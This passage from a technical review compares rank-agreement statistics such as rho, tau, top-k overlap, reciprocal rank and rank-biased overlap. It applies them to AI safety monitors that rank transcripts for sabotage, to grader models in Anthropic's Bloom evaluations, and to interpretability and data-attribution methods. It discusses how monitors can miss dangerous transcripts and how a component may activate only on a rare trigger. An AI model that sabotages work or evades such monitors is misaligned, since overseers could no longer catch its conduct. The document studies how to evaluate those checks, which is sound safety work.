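Gupta and colleagues used Spearman's rho to compare Bloom's 11 candidate graders with their 40 hand labels, which covered 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the human scores at 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The candidates varied widely. Anthropic's announcement of the tool gives 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

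Forty transcripts leave each figure imprecise, but gaps as large as the one between Opus 4.1 and o4-mini still make part of the choice between models easy. Gupta and colleagues warn that the two leading models probably had an advantage, because the team refined its prompts by studying those models' mistakes. The sample averages only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to test the top of the ranking for any single behaviour. A single correlation uses all 40 transcripts, although pooling the behaviours can make agreement look better than it is within each one.

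Even so, Gupta and colleagues say they care more about agreement at the extremes than over the whole range of scores, because they often use a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. They grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error. The causes of these disagreements included highly technical transcripts and different readings of borderline behaviour.

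The team could not have established this from rho alone. On transcripts that people score from 3 to 10, a grader that always scores two points lower has a rho of 1, but it turns every 7 or 8 into a 5 or 6, which is below Bloom's threshold. The correlation helped the team choose among 11 candidates, but comparing score groups was the better test of how they would use the one they chose.

### Reproducing the order of search systems

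The case for correlation over the whole ranking is strongest when people want the complete order. In NIST's search evaluations, many teams submit systems, human assessors label how relevant the retrieved passages are, and the labels determine a leaderboard. A team in twentieth place wants to know whether it really did better than the team in twenty-first.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers developed UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model rate each passage from 0 to 3. They validated it by ranking the systems once with the human labels and once with the automatic ones, then calculating Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, repeated this check with several models and compared the results with the original study's results for GPT-4o. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two sets of labels agree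 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and FLAN-T5-large, the smallest model they tested.

| Evaluation | Systems | GPT-4o, tau | GPT-4o, kappa | FLAN-T5-large, tau | FLAN-T5-large, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.893 | 0.361 | 0.862 | 0.050 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.943 | 0.351 | 0.717 | 0.036 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.911 | 0.308 | 0.868 | 0.062 |

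The 35 systems in the 2023 evaluation form 595 pairs. If there are no ties, GPT-4o's labels put about 26 of them in the wrong order and FLAN-T5-large's about 39. FLAN-T5-large's individual labels were barely better than chance, yet it ranked the systems nearly as well as GPT-4o. This is probably because each system's score averages many labels, so errors that affect all systems alike leave their order mostly unchanged. This can fail, as in the 2020 result, where FLAN-T5-large misordered about 14% of pairs.

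Farzi and Dietz conclude that smaller models may be enough to rank systems but that accurate labels require larger ones. The same distinction applies to Bloom, whose benchmark ranks 16 AI models using thousands of graded transcripts. A grader might put the models in the right order and still often misjudge whether a particular transcript shows sabotage. Researchers therefore need to calculate correlation on the items they intend to rank.

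In its one comparison of model rankings, Anthropic found that Bloom put four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when making decisions. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. But the two evaluations were not independent, because the team gave Bloom example transcripts modelled on the earlier one.

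Even for leaderboards, not everyone accepts equal weighting, and it was for comparisons of this kind that Yilmaz and colleagues developed AP correlation.

### What random subsets can miss

Critics of LDS object that random subsets mainly test the sum of many small effects, while a developer investigating a harmful behaviour often wants to find the few largest. Suppose ten training examples each raise a harmful tendency by 10 units, 10,000 others each raise or lower it by 1, and the effects simply add up. An example's contribution to the variance between random subsets is proportional to the square of its effect, so the small effects together contribute ten times as much as the large ones (10,000 × 1² = 10,000, compared with 10 × 10² = 1,000).

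A method that scored the small effects perfectly but gave the ten large ones a score of 0 would have an LDS of about 0.95. A method that found only the ten large ones would have an LDS of about 0.3. Removing the ten highest-scoring examples would lower the tendency by 10 units with the first method and by 100 with the second.

LDS can also understate the importance of training examples when many of them contain the same concept. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a reduced training set may still have enough of these examples to preserve the concept. The model's output then changes little until their number falls below some threshold. If 1,000 examples teach a bad habit and 100 are enough, almost every random half of the data will contain between 450 and 550 of them. Every retrained model will have the habit, and LDS will not show that removing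 all 1,000 would eliminate it.

Smaller subsets can help with this. Kreer and colleagues drew subsets containing 10% to 70% of the examples under study. In the example above, a 10% subset would contain about 100 of the harmful examples. That is close to the threshold, so some retrained models would have the habit and others would not. Researchers can also add a direct test of the largest effects. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs* reports both LDS and the results of retraining after removing each method's top-ranked data, with random removal as a control. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* accepts that LDS is still appropriate for questions about a single numerical outcome. LDS therefore still has a use, but a high score doesn't show that a method has found the most important examples.

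### Examples that matter only in combination

LDS also assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a case in which perfectly accurate scores fail the test. There are four groups of training data, and the model succeeds only if its training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of groups has a predicted value of 1/2. In reality, four of the six pairs succeed, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail. Since the predictions are all equal, the correlation is undefined.

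Heidari and colleagues found a similar loss in experiments. They trained small language models from scratch on subsets of eight groups of examples. Each question required three relations, and two interchangeable groups taught each relation. They then fitted several statistical models to the results and tested them on new subsets. A kernel regression that allowed for interactions made direct predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true outcomes. LDS instead requires predictions that are sums of individual scores, and when they used the regression's Shapley values as those scores, the correlation fell to 0.39. A purely additive model had a correlation of 0.34 either way. They conclude that LDS is not enough on its own to evaluate models that include interactions.

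They built that task to contain strong interactions, and the loss may be smaller elsewhere. When they fine-tuned a larger language model, Qwen2-7B, on associations between sports and music, an additive model explained 58% of the variation in new outcomes and their own interaction model explained 67%. Park and colleagues had chosen the sum deliberately, because the vast majority of attribution methods are additive, and LDS therefore tests the assumption those methods rely on.

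The objection therefore applies to the sum more than to the correlation. *GRASP* (2026) describes additive prediction as brittle when the training data contains duplicates or clusters of related documents. It adds an interaction term to the prediction but keeps the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. Heidari and colleagues' direct predictions work the same way and would give a correlation of 1 in the four-group example. But a developer who wants to filter examples one at a time still needs individual scores, which omit the interactions whichever statistic is used to check them.

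## The case for judging only the top of the ranking

When a proxy is only a first filter, the team checks just its highest-ranked items with the oracle and acts on the oracle's results. Full-rank correlation, however, gives the unchecked items as much weight as the checked ones.

Suppose a monitor ranks 10,000 transcripts and reviewers read the first 50. A harmless transcript among the 50 only takes up some reading time, but a dangerous one in position 3,000 goes unnoticed. The order of the harmless transcripts further down doesn't matter, and neither does the order of the first 50 if the reviewers read them all. The ranking's usefulness depends on how many dangerous transcripts are in the part they read, or how far they would have to read to find them all.

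Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have developed this argument in the most detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda suggests directly checking the components with the highest estimated importance. He argues that, for this purpose, false negatives matter far more than false positives or errors in the size of an effect.

Safety teams use the same pattern. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features, or latents. The researchers first selected the latents whose activity changed most over a problematic round of training, then tested only those.

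### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers use these two methods to find which components of a language model produce a behaviour. A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. A component's activation is the value it produces while the model processes a prompt.

Activation patching is the direct test, and it requires a pair of prompts that differ in a key detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used one prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that does the same for Beijing. To test one component, a researcher would:

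1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record the probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and save the component's activation.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but replace that one activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how much the probability of "Spain" changes.

The effect of component n is:

I(n) = L(Barcelona prompt, with n's activation from the Beijing prompt) − L(Barcelona prompt)

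Here L is the negative log probability of the correct answer. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of the effect, so those that strongly support the answer and those that strongly oppose it both appear near the top. This partly answers the objection that a top-k statistic ignores the useful items at the bottom of an attribution ranking.

Step 3 needs a separate run for each component. If each neuron counts separately at each position in the text, a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron components in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

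Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient:

Î(n) = (n's activation on the Beijing prompt − n's activation on the Barcelona prompt) × ∂L/∂n

The gradient ∂L/∂n is the rate at which L changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at this rate all the way to the new value. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, give an estimate for every component at once. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times, though he noted that there are smarter ways to use activation patching than testing everything.

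Attribution patching is therefore the proxy, and activation patching is the oracle. Kramár and colleagues sort the components by their attribution patching estimates, then run activation patching on them one at a time in that order, a step they call verification.

### Two causes of missed components

Because verification removes false positives, Kramár and colleagues concentrated on components that attribution patching ranked far too low. They found two causes.

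One is saturated attention, where an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token in the text, so a small change in the underlying score hardly affects the weight. Suppose the score for a token is 6, which gives a weight of 99.8% on the logistic curve. If patching lowers the score to −2, the weight falls 88 percentage points to 12%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 2 points, because the curve is almost flat at 6. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

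The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time, then average the absolute values. Blocking a layer removes the paths through it, so effects that cancelled before may no longer do so. This takes one backward pass per layer.

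They focused on the top of the ranking, so they did not measure how common false positives were or how closely the estimated effects matched the true ones, since verification would correct both.

### The cost of verified recall

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues introduced the cost of verified recall, which is the total computation needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. This includes the computation for the estimates and for every check. If the ranking were ideal and the estimates took no computation, the total would be exactly K checks.

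In the ten-transcript example, proxy A ranked the three most harmful transcripts correctly but reversed the order of the rest, proxy B ranked the most harmful transcript sixth, and proxy C reversed the order of the top three. The table shows how many transcripts a reviewer must read, in each proxy's order, to find the K most harmful. It leaves out the cost of running the proxy.

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | Relative cost |
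|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Proxy A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.20 |
| Proxy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2.52 |
| Proxy C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1.56 |

The last column summarises all ten values of K in one number, using the formula from Kramár and colleagues:

relative cost = exp( Σ (1/K) ln(C_K / K) / Σ (1/K) )

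C_K is the number of items that must be checked to find the top K, and its ideal value is K. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, so checking twice the ideal number counts the same at K = 10 as at K = 1,000, apart from the weights. The weight of 1/K gives each order of magnitude a similar total weight. Without it, the 900 values of K from 101 to 1,000 would have nine times the total weight of the first 100.

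Proxy A has the lowest relative cost, although its Kendall's tau was only 0.07. Finding the top four or more takes less work with Proxy C, but the single number doesn't show this. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem. Blocking the gradient layer by layer takes a lot of computation up front, so their summary can make it look worse than a simpler method even when it finds components that the simpler method misses. They advise readers to look at the full curves.

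The number of checks needed to find the K most important components depends on which of them comes last in the proxy's ranking, so one badly ranked component can greatly increase it. Suppose 95 of the 100 most important components are among the first 200 in the ranking and the last is in position 5,000. Finding all 100 takes 5,000 checks, but finding 90 takes fewer than 200. Kramár and colleagues plotted the work needed for both 100% and 90% recall on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. The 90% curves showed that only a small minority of important components were hard to find. A researcher who wants a rough picture of a mechanism may accept 90% recall, but someone trying to disable a harmful mechanism may not, since the components left out could keep it working.

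Attribution patching beat the other methods tested, including patching components in groups, and the two fixes improved it further. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts.

False positives still matter in this measure, because each one adds a check. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that, with a fixed budget, false positives can effectively cause false negatives by using up the checks before the search reaches an important component. Monitors have the same problem when the base rate is low, since false alarms can take up all of the reviewers' time. The argument from verification doesn't apply where nobody checks the proxy's output, as when software automatically blocks whatever a monitor flags.

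### When the filter fails unnoticed

Researchers can calculate the cost of verified recall only if they already know which components have the largest effects. Kramár and colleagues got this ground truth by testing modest-sized models on a small set of prompts. In ordinary use, someone who has checked 1,000 components doesn't know whether the most important one is further down the ranking.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) used attribution patching to screen 1,600 attention heads, but a coding error cut off the gradient at every layer, so the estimates included only each head's direct effect. The estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects, and the 20 highest-ranked heads had 48% of the total effect of the true top 20. After the researchers corrected the code, their share rose to 92%. The researchers had described the faulty version as "a screen, not a measurement" and judged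 every reported set of heads by exact intervention. The exact checks protected them from reporting unimportant heads but couldn't recover the important ones that the screen had dropped.

A filter that works on one model may also fail on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two patching methods on models that turn images and instructions into actions, and found no significant correlation for π0.5 (Spearman's rho was 0.10). A low correlation means the filter needs testing, but it doesn't prove that the top of the ranking is wrong. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a visual model built on a map of neural connections, a mismatched baseline reduced agreement over all connections from about 0.9 to below 0.2, yet a true top-20 connection still outranked a randomly chosen connection from outside the top 20 more than 93% of the time.

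### A bound on the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues also developed a way to test for missed components without checking components one by one. They set aside the highest-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest, each containing perhaps 1% or 3% of them. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect.

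They then ask how large the effect could be, given the noise. For a threshold θ, the test statistic is:

t = (θ − |mean with the component − mean without it|) / standard error

A large t means that the data would be surprising if the true effect were as big as θ. Suppose the two means differ by 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01. With many samples, a one-sided test at 99% confidence requires a t of about 2.33, so it rules out any effect above roughly 0.043. Calculating this limit for every remaining component and taking the highest gives a bound on the largest missed effect. If that bound is 0.043 and the tenth-largest effect found by direct checking is 0.2, then at that confidence no missed component belongs in the top ten.

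In one of their examples, the search had missed a component with a large effect, and the test found it reasonably early. In another, which averaged over many prompts, there was no large miss, and the bound kept tightening with more samples. In that second example, the test took much less computation than checking the top 1,024 components on every pair of prompts.

Interactions between components bias the test's estimates, although using small subsets reduces this bias, and the calculation assumes roughly normal data. The test also depends on testing thousands of components in a single run. Reviewers have to read transcripts one at a time, so a team using a monitor can't look for misses as quickly.

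The bound also does not cover flaws in the ground truth. Kramár and colleagues note that a component may matter greatly on one prompt but have a small average effect over many, so it would rank low even in the ground truth. Both measurements could therefore miss a component that activates only on a rare trigger.

### Two corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reduce the error by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes:

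corrected estimate = Î + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of L as the activation varies. Dividing the size of the added term by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score that can be computed before any activation patching. A high score means curvature could substantially change the estimate. On the model Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, but a false flag only leads to an unnecessary correction.

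The researchers tested GPT-2 on a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. One head, L4H11, had the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so they would have flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The reported overlaps imply that someone checking heads in ranked order would have needed 27 checks to find all of the true top ten before the correction and 12 after it. Even without the correction, finding nine of the ten took at most 15 checks.

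Kendall's tau hardly changed, falling from 0.568 to 0.567. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and moving one head up 15 places reorders only 15 of them. A researcher who looked only at tau would have concluded the correction did nothing.

The correction can also make the estimates worse. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for one curvature term to describe. Splitting the change into five steps lowered the error to 18%. In the saturated-attention example above, the reliability score would be about 4, which is a clear warning. But a single correction would raise the predicted fall only from 2 points to 10, and the true fall is 88.

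Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the oracle to correct the proxy. They tested layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each and allowed 256 exact measurements per layer. They used 64 on a representative sample, calculated the median error of attribution patching in that sample, and adjusted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by that amount. They used the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

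Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with both approaches, so the adjustment made almost no difference to anyone looking for the most important neurons. Both approaches measured the highest-ranked neurons exactly, and the adjustment mainly improved the estimates for thousands of neurons with small effects, which would help someone who needs accurate effect sizes throughout the layer.

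Lowering the average error can conflict with finding the top-ranked items. In a related experiment across many prompts, Zhang and colleagues used estimates of curvature to decide which attention heads to measure. In one setting, the average error fell by 11%, but recall of the top ten heads also fell, from 99.2% to 97.0%, or about one extra missed head in every four or five prompts.

In their control experiment, they calculated the adjustment from the highest-ranked neurons instead of a representative sample, and this increased the error in eight of nine settings. Checks at the top of a ranking are therefore a poor guide to the proxy's errors further down, and reusing them to calculate an adjustment can increase the error.

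### When reciprocal rank is the right measure

Reciprocal rank suits a search that ends when someone finds one item. For example, an auditor who needs only one confirmed case of sabotage to halt a model's release can stop at the first. If the search is for the oracle's top item, that item's position in the proxy's list is also the cost of verified recall for K = 1, excluding the cost of running the proxy.

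Choosing one latent whose activity will be changed to steer a model is a similar case. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested how often different scores ranked first the latent with the largest measured effect on the output. Among latents that had passed an initial filter, attribution did this more often than two other scores. It was almost always right for small changes in activity and less reliable for very large ones, where the gradient approximation becomes inaccurate. If the researcher will use the first latent without testing the others, only first place matters, so reciprocal rank gives slightly too much credit by counting second place as half.

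Reciprocal rank is misleading when several items matter. Suppose five of 1,000 transcripts show sabotage. One monitor ranks them 1st, 400th, 600th, 800th and 900th, and a second monitor ranks them 2nd to 6th. The first monitor has a reciprocal rank of 1 and the second has 0.5, but to find all five, a reviewer would have to read 900 transcripts with the first monitor and six with the second.

Reciprocal rank is also a poor measure of effort when the item is far down the list. A drop from position 100 to position 200 requires another 100 checks but lowers the reciprocal rank by only 0.005. The average reciprocal rank across searches has the same distortion. A team planning its workload should report the position itself.

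### Choosing k

The review budget often determines k, which answers the usual objection that k is arbitrary in top-k statistics. The choice does matter, since it changed the winner in the ten-transcript example. If reviewers can read 50 transcripts, the relevant figure is the share of the worst cases that appear in the first 50, and the team can set k to 50 before seeing any results.

When a tool's users have different budgets, its developers can report the result for a range of k. Zhang and Wang did this for a task in which the model must produce a number larger than an earlier one. The table shows the overlap between the estimated and true top k heads.

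| Model and method | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attribution patching | 70.1% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-2, five-step correction | 83.2% | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Pythia-410M, attribution patching | 76.0% | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| Pythia-410M, one-step correction | 80.4% | 65.0% | 51.0% |
| Pythia-410M, five-step correction | 79.6% | 64.8% | 51.3% |

On GPT-2, the corrected method is better at all three depths, so the choice of depth doesn't affect the conclusion. On Pythia-410M, both corrections beat plain attribution patching at all three depths, but their order changes between k = 10 and k = 20. The two corrections differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little to base a choice on. Agreement is strongest at the very top of the ranking, since the overlap falls as k grows even though the overlap expected by chance rises.

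If two curves cross with a wide gap on either side, as those for proxies A and C do, no single k is right for everyone, and users need to know their budget to choose. Anyone who wants one number has to decide how much each depth should count. Kramár and colleagues did this with their 1/K weights, which include the whole ranking but count the first few positions most.

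## The case for weighting the top more heavily

A fixed cutoff treats all items above it as equally important and all items below it as equally unimportant. Suppose a proxy ranks 10,000 transcripts exactly as the oracle does, except that it places one transcript too low. The table shows how much two statistics fall depending on where that transcript moves.

| Move in the proxy's list | Fall in top-50 overlap | Fall in RBO, p = 0.98 |
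|---|---|---|
| From 1st to 50th | 0 | 0.075 |
| From 50th to 51st | 0.02 | 0.00015 |
| From 51st to 5,000th | 0 | 0.004 |

Top-50 overlap changes only with the smallest move. That is correct for a team that will read exactly 50 transcripts, because the other two moves don't change what they read. Someone who might stop after 10 or continue to 200 would care more about those two. Supporters of top-weighted overlap therefore want a statistic that falls most when the worst transcript drops down the ranking, and that has no cutoff where moving one place suddenly counts.

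### Three requirements

Webber and colleagues designed RBO to meet three requirements that, they found, no existing measure met together.

The measure must work for lists that share only some items. Corsi and Urbano point out that rho, tau and AP correlation all require the same items in both rankings. Two attribution tools that each return 1,000 documents from a corpus of billions will rarely return the same 1,000. If a researcher calculated tau on the shared documents alone, two lists with only two documents in common would score 1 if they put those two in the same order.

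The agreement statistic must also give high ranks more weight. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014) gives the example of search engines, where a change in the third result should matter more than a change in the 103rd.

Finally, the measure must stay consistent as people see more of the lists. Overlap at a single depth can rise or fall as the depth increases, so the result for the top 20 only loosely limits the result for the top 100. Webber and colleagues wanted any further evidence to narrow the range of possible scores.

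### A reader who may stop at any depth

RBO's imaginary reader compares two lists from the top and continues past each depth with probability p. The reader stops at depth d with probability (1 − p)p^(d−1), which is the weight RBO gives to the overlap at that depth. RBO is therefore the average overlap at the depth where the reader stops. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes a reader with p close to 1 as "patient".

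The average stopping depth, d, is 1/(1 − p), which gives the rule Anders and colleagues used, p = 1 − 1/d. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) uses the same reasoning to set p = 0.9 for lists of ten words. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which compares language models' rankings of 13 texts with human rankings, instead chooses p so that the first five ranks have about 86% of the weight.

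These two rules are nearly the same, so a researcher only has to choose a depth. Setting d = 5 in the first rule gives p = 0.8, which puts 86% of the weight on the first five ranks. For any larger d, the first d ranks get 85% or 86% of the weight.

However, readers with the same p stop at very different depths. When p is 0.98, the average depth is 50, but half of them stop by depth 35 and 13% continue past depth 100. This is a reasonable model of a published tool's many users, whose budgets differ. Top-50 overlap remains the better choice for a team that always reads 50 transcripts.

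### Bounds from the first part of each list

RBO is defined for lists of any length, but researchers often have only the first few items. *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) gives an example with six known items in each list and p = 0.8.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | f | a | d | c | b | g |
| Second list | a | f | d | g | c | e |
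| Overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

These six depths contribute 0.485 to the score. The rest depends on items that nobody has seen yet:

- **Lower bound, 0.619.** The lists never share another item. The five shared items still count at greater depths, so the overlap is 5/7 at depth 7, 5/8 at depth 8, and so on.
- **Upper bound, 0.747.** The two unmatched items, b and e, appear next in the lists that lack them, and the lists match from then on.
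- **Point estimate, 0.703.** The overlap stays at 5/6 for every greater depth.

Adding a seventh item to each list cannot lower RBO's lower bound or raise its upper bound, so RBO meets the third requirement. The overlap at a single depth can rise or fall as the depth increases. In this example, it falls from 1 to 0.75 between depths 3 and 4, then rises again.

The distance between the bounds depends on p and on how much of the lists is available. Corsi and Urbano generated 100,000 pairs of artificial rankings. When the shorter list had at most 25 items, the average distance was 0.01 at p = 0.8 and 0.20 at p = 0.95. When it had more than 50 items, the average was about 0.01 even at p = 0.95. Tied items add further uncertainty.

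They note that papers usually report only the point estimate. That is harmless for long lists, but if a team compares two attribution tools on their top 20 documents at p = 0.95, the gap between the upper and lower bounds could easily be larger than the difference between the two tools' scores.

### Rank-biased measures for sets and rankings

RBO needs two rankings, but many safety comparisons involve at least one unordered set. The rbstar toolkit, which Moffat and colleagues released in 2025, combines RBO with three measures that use the same geometric weights. *Rank-Biased Quality Measurement for Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2024) introduced two of them, rank-biased recall and rank-biased alignment.

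| Proxy | Oracle | Measure | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Set | Rank-biased precision | A monitor's scores and reviewers' yes-or-no labels |
| Set | Ranking | Rank-biased recall | The documents a keyword filter removes and a ranking of documents by influence |
| Ranking | Ranking | RBO or rank-biased alignment | A grader's and an expert's ordering of transcripts by severity |
| Set | Set | Ordinary precision and recall | A grader's and an expert's yes-or-no verdicts |

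The last row needs no special measure, because two unordered sets have no top to emphasise.

Rank-biased precision adds up the weights of the positions where the proxy places the oracle's positives:

rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × Σ p^(rank − 1)

Rank-biased precision corrects the weakness of reciprocal rank when several items matter. In the earlier example, one monitor ranked five sabotage transcripts 1st, 400th, 600th, 800th and 900th, and another ranked them 2nd to 6th. The first monitor scored higher on reciprocal rank, 1 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on rank-biased precision at p = 0.9, 0.37 to 0.10. The highest possible rank-biased precision for five transcripts at that p is 0.41.

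The toolkit also reports an upper limit, which is the score if every unlabeled item turned out to be positive. Suppose reviewers read a monitor's first five transcripts, confirm the 1st, 2nd and 4th as sabotage, and clear the other two. At p = 0.8 the score is 0.46, but it would be 0.79 if every unread transcript also showed sabotage. Teams that assume unread transcripts are benign, as METR did for most of its dataset, could report this range to show how much the assumption matters.

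Rank-biased recall weights each document by its position in the oracle's ranking. Suppose two filters each remove three documents. The first removes the oracle's 1st, 2nd and 6th most influential, and the second removes the 2nd, 3rd and 4th. Top-3 overlap is the same for both, because each removed two of the top three. Rank-biased recall at p = 0.8 is 0.43 for the first and 0.39 for the second, which scores lower because it left the most influential document in the data.

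Rank-biased alignment gives each item the geometric mean of its weights in the two lists, so moving an item a few ranks lowers the score very little. It can disagree with RBO even at the same p. In the ten-transcript example at p = 0.9, RBO ranked proxy A first, which had the top three exactly right and the rest reversed. Alignment ranks A last, giving 0.999 to C, 0.997 to B and 0.992 to A, if everything beyond the tenth rank counts as matched. The winner therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on how heavily the top is weighted.

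### Word matching compared with influence

In work on attribution, Anders and colleagues used overlap to test whether a low-compute search for similar documents finds the ones that a compute-heavy influence estimate would select. They used Google's Gemini to write 100 short prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and had six language models complete them. The models were OLMo2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama3.2-1B, Gemma3-1B and two sizes of GPT-2.

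For each prompt and response, they ranked the same 100,000 web documents twice, once by similarity and once by influence. The similarity ranking used BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. The influence ranking used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian. They sorted by the absolute size of the influence, so documents that made a response less likely could also rank near the top. Then they calculated the overlap between the two rankings at every depth from 1 to 100,000.

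The overlap between the two top-100 lists on OLMo2-1B fell from 11% to 1% when a gradient-only estimate that takes less compute replaced EK-FAC. Agreement also varied between prompts, with RBO at p = 0.99 ranging from close to zero to almost perfect, so the average is a poor guide to any single investigation.

The researchers then searched further down each method's ranking for the other method's top 100. The table gives their results for OLMo2-1B and the results expected if the rankings were unrelated.

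| | Found in the other ranking's top 1,000 | Found in its top 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity's top 100 | 34% | about 80% |
| Influence's top 100 | 28% | about 65% |
| Unrelated rankings | 1% | 20% |

The influence ranking was better at recovering the items selected by similarity than the similarity ranking was at recovering those selected by influence. The difference was statistically significant at almost every depth. The other models showed the same pattern, although on Gemma3-1B the gap closed beyond a depth of about 5,000.

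Rho and tau have the same value whichever list comes first, so they cannot show that one ranking recovers the other's top documents more often than the reverse. Top-100 overlap and RBO are also symmetric, so emphasising the top would not have revealed this difference either. The researchers found it only because they compared a short list from one method with a longer list from the other.

Anders and colleagues propose collecting candidates with word matching and refining them with the influence estimate, so the direction of agreement matters. They mixed one method's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and measured how well the other method's scores separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Influence scores separated word matching's top documents from random ones at 0.83, while word-matching scores separated the influence estimate's top documents at only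 0.63. They consider the first result encouraging but acknowledge that word matching may miss many of the most influential documents.

The second result matters more for a first filter. Keeping only the top 1,000 documents by word matching would lose 72 of the 100 that the influence estimate ranks highest. Keeping 20,000, a fifth of the collection, would still lose about 35. Filtering this way would save a lot of computation, but it would be unsafe for an investigator who needs to find every important document.

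The study did not check either ranking against retraining, so it measures agreement between two proxies. A document that ranks high on influence and low on similarity might have shaped the response without sharing its words, or the influence estimate might be wrong. The rise from 1% to 11% with a better estimator is a good sign, but both methods could still rank the same unimportant documents highly. In an example about opening a locked door, a document on the project management method Scrum ranked third by word matching and 9,772nd by the influence estimate. The influence estimate looks more sensible to a human reader, but a document can seem irrelevant to a reader and still affect the model.

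The study also used small models, documents cut to 300 tokens and prompts on everyday subjects, so its percentages may not hold in an investigation of deception in a large model.

### When p decides the winner

Critics object that p is a free choice, and in the ten-transcript example it affected the result, with proxy A scoring highest at p = 0.9 and proxy C at p = 0.98. Supporters can reply that the alternatives involve a similar choice. Top-k overlap requires choosing k, and full-rank correlation weights every position equally, which few users of a filter would choose.

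Choosing p, like choosing k, is much less of a problem if researchers do it before they see the results. Anders and colleagues also plotted the overlap at every depth, which lets readers with other budgets draw their own conclusions. If nobody can name a sensible depth, the best a researcher can do is report results for a range of p and say whether the winning measure changes within it.

### What counts as a high score

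RBO scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Unrelated rankings average 0 on tau, so in Corsi and Urbano's example, a tau of 0.17 with bounds of −0.05 and 0.39 is weak evidence of agreement. Corsi and Urbano knew of no such reference point for RBO.

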